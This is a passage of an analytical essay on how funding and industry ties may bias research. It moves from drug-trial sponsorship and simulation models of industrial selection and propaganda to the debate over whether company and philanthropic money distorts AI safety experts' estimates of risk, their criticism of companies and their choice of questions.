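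Drug companies produce a smaller effect across a much larger body of research. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and four colleagues pooled 75 papers that compared sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, the first ratio implies that about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The evidence on side effects came from only four papers and was too limited to show a difference.

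Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may mainly fund trials of products they already have good reason to expect will work. But Lundh and colleagues also found that sponsored studies were less likely than other studies to have conclusions that matched their results (risk ratio 0.83), which better products wouldn't explain.

The usual checks on research quality did not reveal the funding effect. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard measures of bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

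More recent trials show a similar pattern, though the comparison is weaker. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports results for 409 highly cited trials with industry money. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 per cent of the trials funded entirely by industry and 80 per cent of those that also had other funders. Highly cited trials are more likely than most to have had a positive result, so neither percentage describes drug trials in general.

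### Industrial selection

In the 1980s many doctors prescribed anti-arrhythmic drugs, which suppress irregular heartbeats, hoping to prevent fatal heart attacks. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave 1,500 heart-attack survivors one of two such drugs or a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early. After an average of ten months, 8.3 per cent of the patients on the drugs had died, compared with 3.5 per cent on the placebo, according to Wiki Journal Club. The drugs may have killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people before doctors stopped using them this way.

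Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that this happened without any researcher being corrupt. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed in 1979 that suppressing arrhythmias might save lives, warned that the drugs could be dangerous. The Harvard group judged the drugs by whether patients survived. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less. This method also made the drugs look good, and the manufacturers funded both men.

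Morganroth did not change his views after taking the money. He published many papers, and the manufacturers arranged for him to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such drugs. Winkle began finding signs of deadly side effects and testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. By the middle of the decade, even researchers without industry funding were using heartbeat suppression as their measure.

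Selective publication made the problem worse. In a small trial of another drug of this kind, lorcainide, patients who took it died at nine times the rate of those who did not, and the investigators attributed the difference to chance. According to Sensible Medicine, a specialist journal eventually published the trial, after the major journals had shown no interest, under a title that described it as an example of publication bias.

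Holman and Bruner identify three conditions that together produce "industrial selection": researchers begin with different methods, the field rewards productivity, and industry can choose whom to fund. They built a computer model in which funding cannot affect what anyone believes, to rule out the explanation that the money swayed the cardiologists unconsciously.

The model has 20 researchers and two options, giving no drug, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and giving the drug, which succeeds 45 per cent of the time. In each round every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option he or she currently thinks better. Researchers then update their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. Their methods differ, so a researcher with a lenient measure of success may see the drug succeed 52 per cent of the time. Now and then someone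 leaves, and a newcomer learns the method of an existing researcher. The chance of learning it from researcher *k* is

*E*<sub>k</sub> / (*E*<sub>1</sub> + *E*<sub>2</sub> + … + *E*<sub>n</sub>),

where *E* is the number of trials each existing researcher runs per round.

Next, industry funds extra trials for any researcher whose method makes the drug look good enough, for example by showing a success rate above 48 per cent. Suppose a researcher runs 75 trials a round, which is typical in her field, and gets funding for another 100. Her chance of training the next newcomer rises from about 5 to about 11 per cent. Her results also make up more of the evidence her colleagues see.

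The more money industry gave, the less often the simulated field settled on the better option. When all the researchers used the same method, industry had no basis for choosing among them, and its money had no such effect. Methodological diversity did some harm even without industry, because some simulated fields drifted towards a misleading method by chance.

Holman and Bruner then added to their model a public agency that supported the most productive researchers. This made the field less reliable, because companies had already made the researchers they favoured more productive by funding them, and those researchers now received public money as well. An independent funder that rewards past success can therefore strengthen a bias that industry created. The field became more reliable when the agency ignored industry-funded trials in judging productivity.

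### A small example with numbers

A simple calculation shows the effect of selection. Suppose half the research groups in a field use method A, whose results please the funder 60 per cent of the time, and half use method B, whose results please the funder 40 per cent of the time. If each method is funded in proportion to its pleasing results, and its share of the field is proportional to its funding, the ratio of A groups to B groups grows by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in every round. After five rounds the ratio is 1.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 7.6 to 1, which gives method A 88 per cent of the field even though nobody has lied or changed methods.

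Money from another funder can slow this down, but a lot depends on how that funder hands it out. The table shows method A's share of the field under three arrangements.

| Round | All money follows pleasing results | Half does; half follows each method's current size | Half does; half is split equally between the methods |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 69% | 60% | 57% |
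| 3 | 77% | 64% | 58% |
| 4 | 84% | 69% | 59% |
| 5 | 88% | 73% | 59% |

A second funder that supports groups in proportion to their size only delays method A's takeover, but one that deliberately keeps both methods in use holds A's share at about 59 per cent indefinitely.

The numbers would change if the funder could not tell which results it likes or did not always reward them, if groups switched methods, or if an outside test exposed a method that gives wrong answers. The 88 per cent refers to methods, while the proportion of all results that please the funder rises only from 50 to 58 per cent over the five rounds. Someone who looked only at the conclusions might therefore not notice that one method had nearly vanished.

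The arithmetic does not depend on a profit motive. A philanthropy convinced that AI is likely to escape human control could favour groups whose methods tend to reveal dangerous behaviour, and a company could favour groups whose methods tend to show that the danger is manageable. When a single philanthropy supplies most of the field's donated money, as Coefficient did in 2025, other donors can do little to offset its preferences. But if a funder's preferred method is also the more accurate one, the same process is scientific progress. Distinguishing bias from progress requires an independent check on accuracy, and hardly any exists for forecasts of human extinction.

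### Misleading people with true results

Policy makers can form false beliefs even when every study is sound and no interested party funded any of them. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a strategy that tobacco companies used, in which a propagandist passes on other people's genuine results, but only those that suit the propagandist's case.

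Their scientists compare an old treatment, known to work 50 per cent of the time, with a new one that is slightly better, say 55 per cent. The scientists don't know whether the new treatment's true rate is 55 or 45 per cent. Those who think it promising test it, share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and in most runs the whole group reaches the right answer. Policy makers run no tests. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and listen to some of the scientists. In each round, the propagandist sees all the scientists' results and sends the policy makers only those in which the new treatment did worse than the old one.

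Suppose 20 scientists each test the new treatment ten times per round. It will succeed in fewer than five of the ten tests about 26 per cent of the time, so chance alone gives the propagandist around five misleading results to share. Consider a minister who hears directly from ten of the scientists. In a typical round, their evidence multiplies her odds that the new treatment is better by (0.55/0.45)<sup>10</sup>, or about 7.4. The propagandist's selection multiplies the same odds by about 0.042. The combined effect is

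7.4 × 0.042 ≈ 0.31,

and she becomes surer of the wrong answer with every round, while the scientists become surer of the right one. If she heard from all 20, the scientists' evidence would multiply her odds by about 55, for a combined effect of 2.3, and she would reach the truth. On these numbers she needs to hear from at least 16 of them.

She counts some results twice here, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the pattern remained.

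Large studies protect policy makers much better than large numbers of scientists do. If each scientist ran 1,000 tests instead of ten, fewer than one study in a thousand would point the wrong way, leaving the propagandist almost nothing to share. Adding scientists who run small studies often makes things worse for a minister who still listens to only ten scientists, because it gives the propagandist more results that are wrong by chance. A propagandist who pays for research does best to split the budget into the smallest possible studies and publish only the convenient ones. Sharing other people's work is cheaper and harder to detect, though, and in many cases it misleads policy makers more effectively.

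The policy makers in the model are rather naive, since they treat everything they receive as a fair sample. A real official who knows that a source shares only one kind of result can give those results less weight. The model therefore shows the conditions under which selective sharing can work, but not how often it succeeds.

Selective reporting can bias the evidence on AI risk in either direction. A company can mislead people without saying anything false by publicising only the tests its model passed, and a campaign group can do the same by circulating only the tests the model failed. An official shown a striking test result should ask how many other tests the evaluators ran and how those came out.

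### Industry money in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla looked for financial ties between large technology companies and the computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They checked professors' published CVs and websites for awards or grants from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 per cent) had received such money at some point in their careers. Of the 33 who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015, 19 (58 per cent) had received it. That number rose to 32 when they also counted graduate funding and past jobs.

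These data have large gaps. Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine the funding of 118 other professors, 16 of whom worked on AI ethics. The true share of ethics researchers with company money could be anywhere from 39 to 71 per cent, depending on how many of those 16 had it. The companies also don't seem to have singled out ethicists, since 58 per cent of all the AI faculty with known funding had taken their money. The four universities are among the richest in the field, and a single award from years ago counts the same as a current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot show that the companies meant to influence anyone, but they do document how few AI ethicists at these universities have never had a financial connection to the industry.

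Company funding is also associated with greater influence within the field. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022, the last year of their data. These figures are minimums, because some authors don't acknowledge their funders. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 per cent of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also cited one another disproportionately, though the difference was small.

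That resembles the part of Holman and Bruner's model in which funded researchers gain influence. It isn't evidence of bias by itself, since companies can afford more computing power and may back better researchers. Gnewuch and Ruas measured how often other researchers cited the papers, not whether the papers' conclusions favoured the funders.

### Company control over data and publication

A drug company usually needs outside doctors and patients to test a new product, but a technology company can run experiments on its own users and keep the results to itself. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that technology companies' researchers are generally bound by non-disclosure agreements and need approval before they publish.

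A few disputes have made this control visible. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that leaked documents showed Google had told its researchers to "strike a positive tone" and had required staff writing on certain topics to consult its policy and public relations teams. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics there, after she refused to retract a paper on problems with large language models. Google maintained that she had resigned. The former OpenAI employee who spoke to Transformer described a similar review.

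Four Meta staff members gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on the risks its virtual reality products posed to children. They said that Meta had deleted evidence and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. The allegation about the lawyers' advice is the most worrying for anyone who relies on whistleblowers, because whistleblowers can't leak research that nobody carried out.

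Companies can also influence work by outsiders. In the studies of the 2020 election, every experimental design needed Meta's approval, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around that time without telling the journals' reviewers. These reduced such content on its platforms while the researchers were trying to measure its effects. In an earlier project, academics waited almost two years for Facebook data and discovered only after publishing several papers that nearly half of the users with known political preferences were missing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate.

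Most of these cases concern social media, and frontier developers may behave differently. But outside researchers who study unreleased AI models are in a similar position, since the company decides which model they see, how long they have access to it, and which records they get. An honest evaluator can report accurately on everything the company provided and still give a misleading picture of the model.

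### What nobody has shown about AI safety research

Holman and Bruner's first condition, disagreement about methods, clearly holds in AI safety. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Compared with social scientists and others who study AI's effects on society, researchers with technical backgrounds placed less value on studies of real people relative to computational methods. Cost also favors computational methods. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had abandoned an experiment with human participants that would have cost $300,000. Heart researchers in the 1980s had a similar choice between a cheap measure and a more informative one.

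The survey offers less support for the idea that fear for their careers steers researchers away from such studies. One doctoral student described disguising work on social questions as ordinary AI research to satisfy an adviser, but respondents on average rated the effect on their careers at about 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, well below lack of time (2.6) and lack of funding (2.3). Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through one conference, and they asked about studies with human participants, not about criticism of funders. Some interviewees distrusted safety research from AI companies because of its commercial incentives, but their opinion is not a measurement of bias.

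None of these studies compares the conclusions of AI safety research funded by companies, by philanthropies and by neither. A study could do this by following Barnes and Bero and having assessors classify each paper's conclusion without knowing who funded it. It would also need an agreed definition of a result that favours the funder, which is much harder to settle for AI than for drugs. A drug company wants evidence that its drug works, but an AI company might gain from evidence that its models are safe or from evidence that AI is so dangerous that only a few careful companies should build it. Researchers would have to decide which of these results counts as favourable before looking at the papers, because otherwise they could read almost any finding as serving the company that paid for it.

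## Testing the critics' charges against the evidence

Critics of AI risk experts make three different charges, often in the same article. The first is that ties to the industry lead experts to exaggerate the danger, for publicity or to win rules that keep out competitors. The second is that ties stop experts from criticising the companies. The third is that ties commit the field to one worldview, so that it neglects harms that worry other people.

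Each charge leads to different predictions. If ties lead experts to exaggerate the danger, experts with company money should give higher estimates of it than experts without, and their warnings should begin around the time they have something to sell. If ties discourage criticism, people should speak more harshly about a company after leaving it, and groups that depend on its shareholders should treat it more gently than they treat its rivals. If ties narrow the agenda, grants should go to one family of questions, and recipients should share opinions that their evidence does not require. The first two effects can occur in the same person, since an employee might exaggerate how dangerous AI is in general while understating how badly their own employer behaves.

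### Who makes the charges

The Washington Examiner has published several versions of the charge that ties lead people to exaggerate the danger of AI. Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reported a specialist's view that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI are "pure hype", and wrote that the company presents itself as the only developer people can really trust. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, wrote that Anthropic's allies support organisations that warn about AI. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, made the charge of regulatory capture, arguing that Anthropic needs to keep its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Alexander adds another suspected motive, which is to distract people from nearer problems such as plagiarism and water use.

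A different complaint appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center also complained that Anthropic had revised its safety policy in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, three leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.

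The statement accuses a company, not the outside experts who study it. It still bears on whether industry ties mute experts, because a company with a reputation for safety benefits when safety researchers stay silent, and many of them have friends or future jobs there. Bengio made a related point directly to company staff in October, writing that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, since it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He accepted that staff had real reasons to stay, such as access to information, but urged those who put safety first to leave.

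Critics on both the left and the right charge that industry and philanthropic ties narrow the agenda. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the drive to build general AI and the fear of it grew out of the same family of beliefs. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and they say these beliefs draw attention away from people AI already harms. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, describes safety experts as a partisan class posing as neutral and METR as one of that class's organisations.

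### Are experts with company ties more worried?

Alexander's best evidence that experts without company ties are just as worried is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. It covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

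Alexander quotes one figure for the whole sample and does not compare academics with company staff, but the figure still limits how much company staff could account for. If, for illustration, 30 per cent of the respondents worked for companies and all of them gave at least 10 per cent, at least 29 per cent of the others must have done the same for the total to exceed half. Company employees could therefore raise the overall figure, but on any such assumption many people without company jobs share the worry.

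*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an earlier round of the survey, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 respondents. Between 41 and 51 per cent of them put the chance above 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. On one wording the median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16 per cent. The field can therefore sound fairly calm or alarmed depending on whether someone quotes the median or the share above 10 per cent.

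People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer surveys about it. Grace, who has led AI Impacts' survey four times since 2016, defends its methods in the organisation's *FAQ* and thinks people underrate them because of misunderstandings. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. One kind of researcher is therefore less likely to have dominated the sample, but worried researchers within each group could still have answered more often. AI Impacts also belongs to the AI safety community, so the most widely cited evidence about what researchers outside that community think was produced by people inside it. A newer survey had similar results on policy. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers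 questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) does compare people by occupation. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience, and the 111 who replied rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows average ratings for three groups. In the survey, "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

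| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

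Industry respondents were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, the opposite of what the inflation charge predicts. But the groups are so small that the gap of 0.3 between industry and academia could easily be chance. Field's percentages for occupation fit a total of 86 respondents to that question, which would mean 57 academics, 14 people from industry and eight safety researchers. "Industry" also covers any engineer who works on machine learning, and most such engineers do not work for Anthropic or OpenAI.

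The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much too big to dismiss in this way, but it has an obvious source. Most of the safety researchers came from one Cambridge fellowship, with which Field himself was affiliated, and people apply for such fellowships because they already take catastrophic risk seriously. Field found that the least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety theory, and he concludes that the field should explain its concepts better. His data fit equally well with another explanation, that people who find the arguments convincing go on to learn the vocabulary and the rest stop reading.

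Interest in the subject can raise estimates even when no salary is involved. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, answering a question adapted from the 2023 survey before the event started, gave a median answer in the 40 to 60 per cent band, compared with 5 per cent among the AI researchers. The study attributes the gap largely to who chose to attend, but also to changes to the question and two more years of AI progress. When 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential-risk communities answered a similar question in February 2026, their median was 25 per cent, higher than the researchers' but lower than the Harvard audience's.

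Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting political and economic events, have tended to give much lower odds of extinction from AI than AI specialists do. They have nothing to gain from alarm, so their estimates support the suspicion that something about the field pushes its own estimates up. But the best-known comparison of the two groups dates from 2022, before ChatGPT, and a good record on elections and oil prices a year ahead may not carry over to a technology with no precedent. The comparison also can't separate the effect of company money from the effect of who chooses to enter the field.

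Well-known individuals' estimates of the risk of catastrophe show no clear effect of company ties either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent, close to Hinton at 10 to 20 and Bengio at 20. The highest figures come from people at universities and nonprofits: Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville at 99.9 per cent, Yudkowsky above 95, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety above 80. LeCun's is the lowest, at less than 0.01 per cent. The list covers people known for their views on the subject, and they don't all mean the same thing by catastrophe. Some also give different numbers at different times: Alexander quotes Hinton as saying between 10 and 50 per cent.

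Current AI company employees who speak out tend to give estimates of extinction risk within the ordinary range for AI researchers. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger, at Anthropic, gave a similar figure. If their employers were paying them to exaggerate, one would expect their estimates to be noticeably higher than those of the academics in Grace's surveys, but they are not.

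### Warnings that came before the companies

Dario Amodei was discussing the danger from superintelligence before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so his warning cannot have been invented to sell their products. In October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry, he took part in a long recorded discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to reduce that danger. OpenAI did not exist until 2015 or Anthropic until 2021. By 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI, and he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped AI companies could be made to cooperate instead of racing one another. Alexander recounts that Amodei also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help to raise money.

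Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts because some people at the time feared that superintelligent machines would bring significant risks within decades, while others regarded the idea as science fiction. A short version of their results came out in 2014.

This history makes it very hard to believe that Anthropic's founders made up their fears to attract investors, but it has less bearing on the charge of regulatory capture. A founder can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, conclude that only careful companies should build it, and then favour rules that happen to suit his own company. Even if his belief came first, the company now gives him a reason never to revise it. Testing Doescher's version of the charge would require going through Anthropic's proposals bill by bill and comparing what each would cost Anthropic with what it would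 cost a smaller rival. The Center for AI Safety's complaint that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills does not fit well with the simplest version, in which an established company wants the heaviest rules it can get, but it is consistent with a company wanting rules of its own choosing.

Executives also seem to play down the danger in public, which would be odd if they were using alarm to sell their products. In his resignation thread, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press to sound sensible, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a fierce critic of Anthropic, gives an example in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). When a television interviewer asked Amodei in September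 whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to Coxon's complaints and then put the chance of things going wrong at "not all that high", a response Soares regards as slippery.

### How much a resignation is worth

Some people have risked or given up money to warn about AI. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic before his shares had vested.

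How much more such a warning should count depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the expert would give it if the danger were real, divided by the probability that the expert would give it if there were no danger. The listener multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, as with any expert's endorsement. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration. The last column assumes that the listener initially put the chance that the danger was real at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9.

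| Expert | Warns if danger is real | Warns if danger is not real | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief after the warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| Gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Loses by warning | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 57% |

Experts who lose by warning are less likely than others to speak up, but their warnings are the strongest evidence because they would almost never give one without cause. A warning from an expert who gains by it is still some evidence. Ignoring it completely would be right only if that expert would warn just as often whether or not there was any danger.

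The ratio of 12 falls sharply if the listener suspects that a resigning employee stands to gain, perhaps through fame or a better job. Suppose the listener puts the chance of that at one in five. The probability of a warning is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66 if the danger is real, and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16 if it is not. This makes the ratio about 4, the same as for a neutral expert. Coxon's thread made him famous within days, although he could hardly have counted on that when he gave up the shares.

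Selection weakens the evidence further. The ratio of 12 applies to a person the listener had in mind beforehand, but the public hears about employees because they resigned and warned. In a company with 1,000 staff who would all lose by speaking out, the invented numbers imply that 600 would warn if the danger were real and 50 if it were not. A listener would therefore learn very little from a handful of resignations, or even be reassured by them. The 600 is not a realistic estimate, since real employees have many reasons to keep their jobs. But the number of people who leave in protest, and the number who had the same information and stayed, matter more than how dramatic one departure is. Alexander counts dozens who have left AI companies to warn or campaign. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* risked less than Coxon did, but there are many more of them.

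Alexander also uses the word "independent" too loosely. He says neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for a decade before he resigned to speak freely. Kokotajlo is not an independent source for Alexander either, since they wrote the forecast *AI 2027* together.

The same calculation applies to silence. If an employee who would lose by warning says nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.95, or 0.42. For a neutral expert who says nothing, it is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The silence of company scientists should therefore reassure a minister a good deal less than the silence of neutral experts.

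### How shared ties shrink a crowd

Counting experts can mislead as badly as trusting the wrong one. When *n* experts each make an estimate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the average of their estimates is only as reliable as the average of this many independent experts:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If 100 experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, also an illustrative figure, the group counts for as much as 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent experts. Adding more experts can't raise that number above 1/0.3, which is also about 3.3. Ten equally competent experts with uncorrelated errors would carry about three times the weight of the hundred.

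The correlation in this formula is between errors. It rises when two AI researchers rely on the same wrong forecast from the same forum, but not when two astronomers agree on the date of an eclipse because both calculated it correctly. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI risk, and 0.3 may be too high or too low. Ahmed and her colleagues describe campus groups, common reading lists and shared forums, which suggests that the correlation is well above zero among people who entered the field through them. Grace's survey respondents probably have less in common with each other, which is a better reason to take her results seriously than the size of her sample.

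For the same reason, a crowd's judgment is worth more when its members come from rival camps. The signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement include people who want AI stopped and people who want it faster. Hendrycks said they "disagree on almost everything". If their errors had a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 of them would count as about 20 independent judges, compared with three at a correlation of 0.3. But they were judging Anthropic's behavior, so their agreement isn't evidence about how likely AI is to kill everyone, on which Verdon and Soares hold nearly opposite views. Many signatories are novelists, mathematicians and lawyers with no inside knowledge of Anthropic, so they had to rely on published documents and press reports, often the same ones.

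### Have ties muted criticism of the companies?

Some of the evidence fits this charge well. Joe Benton publicly attacked the industry two weeks after he left Anthropic's safety team. He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic was partly lucky to have avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, by contrast, joined Anthropic after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) mentions that he showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. Many employees would do this as a courtesy, but it also gave the funder and the company a chance to object to an essay about whether people who care about safety should work at AI companies.

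Bengio gives a rare first-hand account of how a tie can keep someone quiet. He writes that for years he played down colleagues' arguments that their research was unsafe, because he needed to believe that he could go on doing work he loved. He calls this motivated reasoning. No sponsor was involved, and the bias made him less worried. He still has an interest now, since the same essay invites readers to join his nonprofit, LawZero. But he gains little obvious benefit from admitting to years of self-deception, so the admission is easier to believe than the recruiting.

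People who stay at the companies may keep quiet for reasons other than fear. Coxon described his former colleagues as resigned to the race and trying to make their own part of it safe. Fear and fatalism look alike from outside, but they call for different remedies. Stronger whistleblower protection would help people who are afraid to speak, but not those who think speaking is useless.

Hendrycks has said that some groups were afraid to sign the MisAnthropic Statement, but this is weak evidence unless we know which groups he meant and what they feared. The public list gives his claim some support. It names about 90 of the signatories, including the leaders of the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, all of which campaign for much tighter limits on AI. None of the 90 gives an affiliation with METR, Redwood Research, Epoch AI, FAR AI or Coefficient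 Giving. But there are also respectable reasons not to sign. An organisation that tests models may avoid campaigns against the companies that make them, and some researchers think Anthropic behaves better than its rivals. Hinton and Bengio are also missing from the list, and fear of Anthropic is unlikely to explain either absence.

Open Philanthropy's staff have disputed the idea that its money keeps people quiet. During an online argument, one of them posted roughly thirty links, gathered by a colleague, to public criticism of frontier developers by the funder's staff and grantees. Several grantees had also signed an open letter demanding that AI company employees have the right to warn the public, and others had helped grade the companies' safety practices. When a reader queried the list, the funder conceded that two of the journalists on it worked for a publication it had never supported.

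These examples disprove the strongest form of the charge, that people who take the money never criticise the companies. They can't show how often grantees held back, because nobody records the criticisms people decide not to publish. The list also groups the companies together, when the interesting comparison is between them. Moskovitz and Tuna had invested in Anthropic, so their grantees had more reason to avoid criticising Anthropic than OpenAI or Google. At least one of the links leads to a critique of Anthropic's own research, but a fair test would count what the same grantees wrote about each company after comparable incidents. Since November, when Moskovitz publicly told Anthropic to slow down, grantees who say the same have had little to fear from him, though they may still hold back if they want to work at Anthropic one day.

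### Does the money favour one worldview?

Part of this charge concerns the meaning of "safety". In *The AI Factions*, a guide to the American political debate, Gage (2026) identifies six camps and points out that "safety" means extinction risk to one and bias and discrimination to another. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, likewise describes a range of competing ideologies instead of two sides. A government that appoints "AI safety experts" may hear from only one camp and think it has covered the subject.

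Field's table gives slight evidence of a shared worldview. The safety researchers in his sample were more worried than the academics, more confident that existing methods could produce AGI, and more willing to believe that some AIs may have a welfare that matters. Confidence in existing methods naturally leads to worry, since a danger that needs no new discovery is closer. The link between fearing loss of control of AI and caring about its welfare is harder to explain, unless both ideas circulate in the same places. Eight people from one fellowship cannot settle the matter, but the pattern is what Gebru and Torres would expect.

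Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, has long used its own staff to study the beliefs on which its grants depend. Carlsmith led a team there that examined four hypotheses, which he summarises as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The team produced reports on when AI might match people, how quickly it might then improve, how far it might speed up economic growth, and how it might seize power. Carlsmith says they wanted a thoughtful reader who did not trust them to be able to follow the reasoning and say where it went wrong, though he concedes that most readers would never look so closely. Publishing the reasoning was a safeguard, and more than most foundations offer, but it could not correct the choice of hypotheses, which left out questions such as whether facial recognition leads to wrongful arrests.

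Other funders have offered to pay people who disagree with them, as the FTX Future Fund did with its AI prizes. But entrants had to answer the fund's questions, and its staff would have had a large say in which answers were good. Someone who thought the questions unimportant had nothing to enter. A funder can welcome dissent within its subject and, without being dishonest, still leave other subjects unfunded.

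Election spending shows which camps have money to use, but it is a poor guide to how research is funded. Only three of Gage's six camps spent significant sums on the 2026 midterm elections: the technology right, AI safety, and populists who want to curb the industry's power. The AI ethics camp did not, yet Abdalla and Abdalla found that AI ethicists have often received money from technology companies, so that camp has industry ties too. Most AI safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences have no detectable link to the specialised safety funders, so that research apparently did not depend on the philanthropies' preferences.

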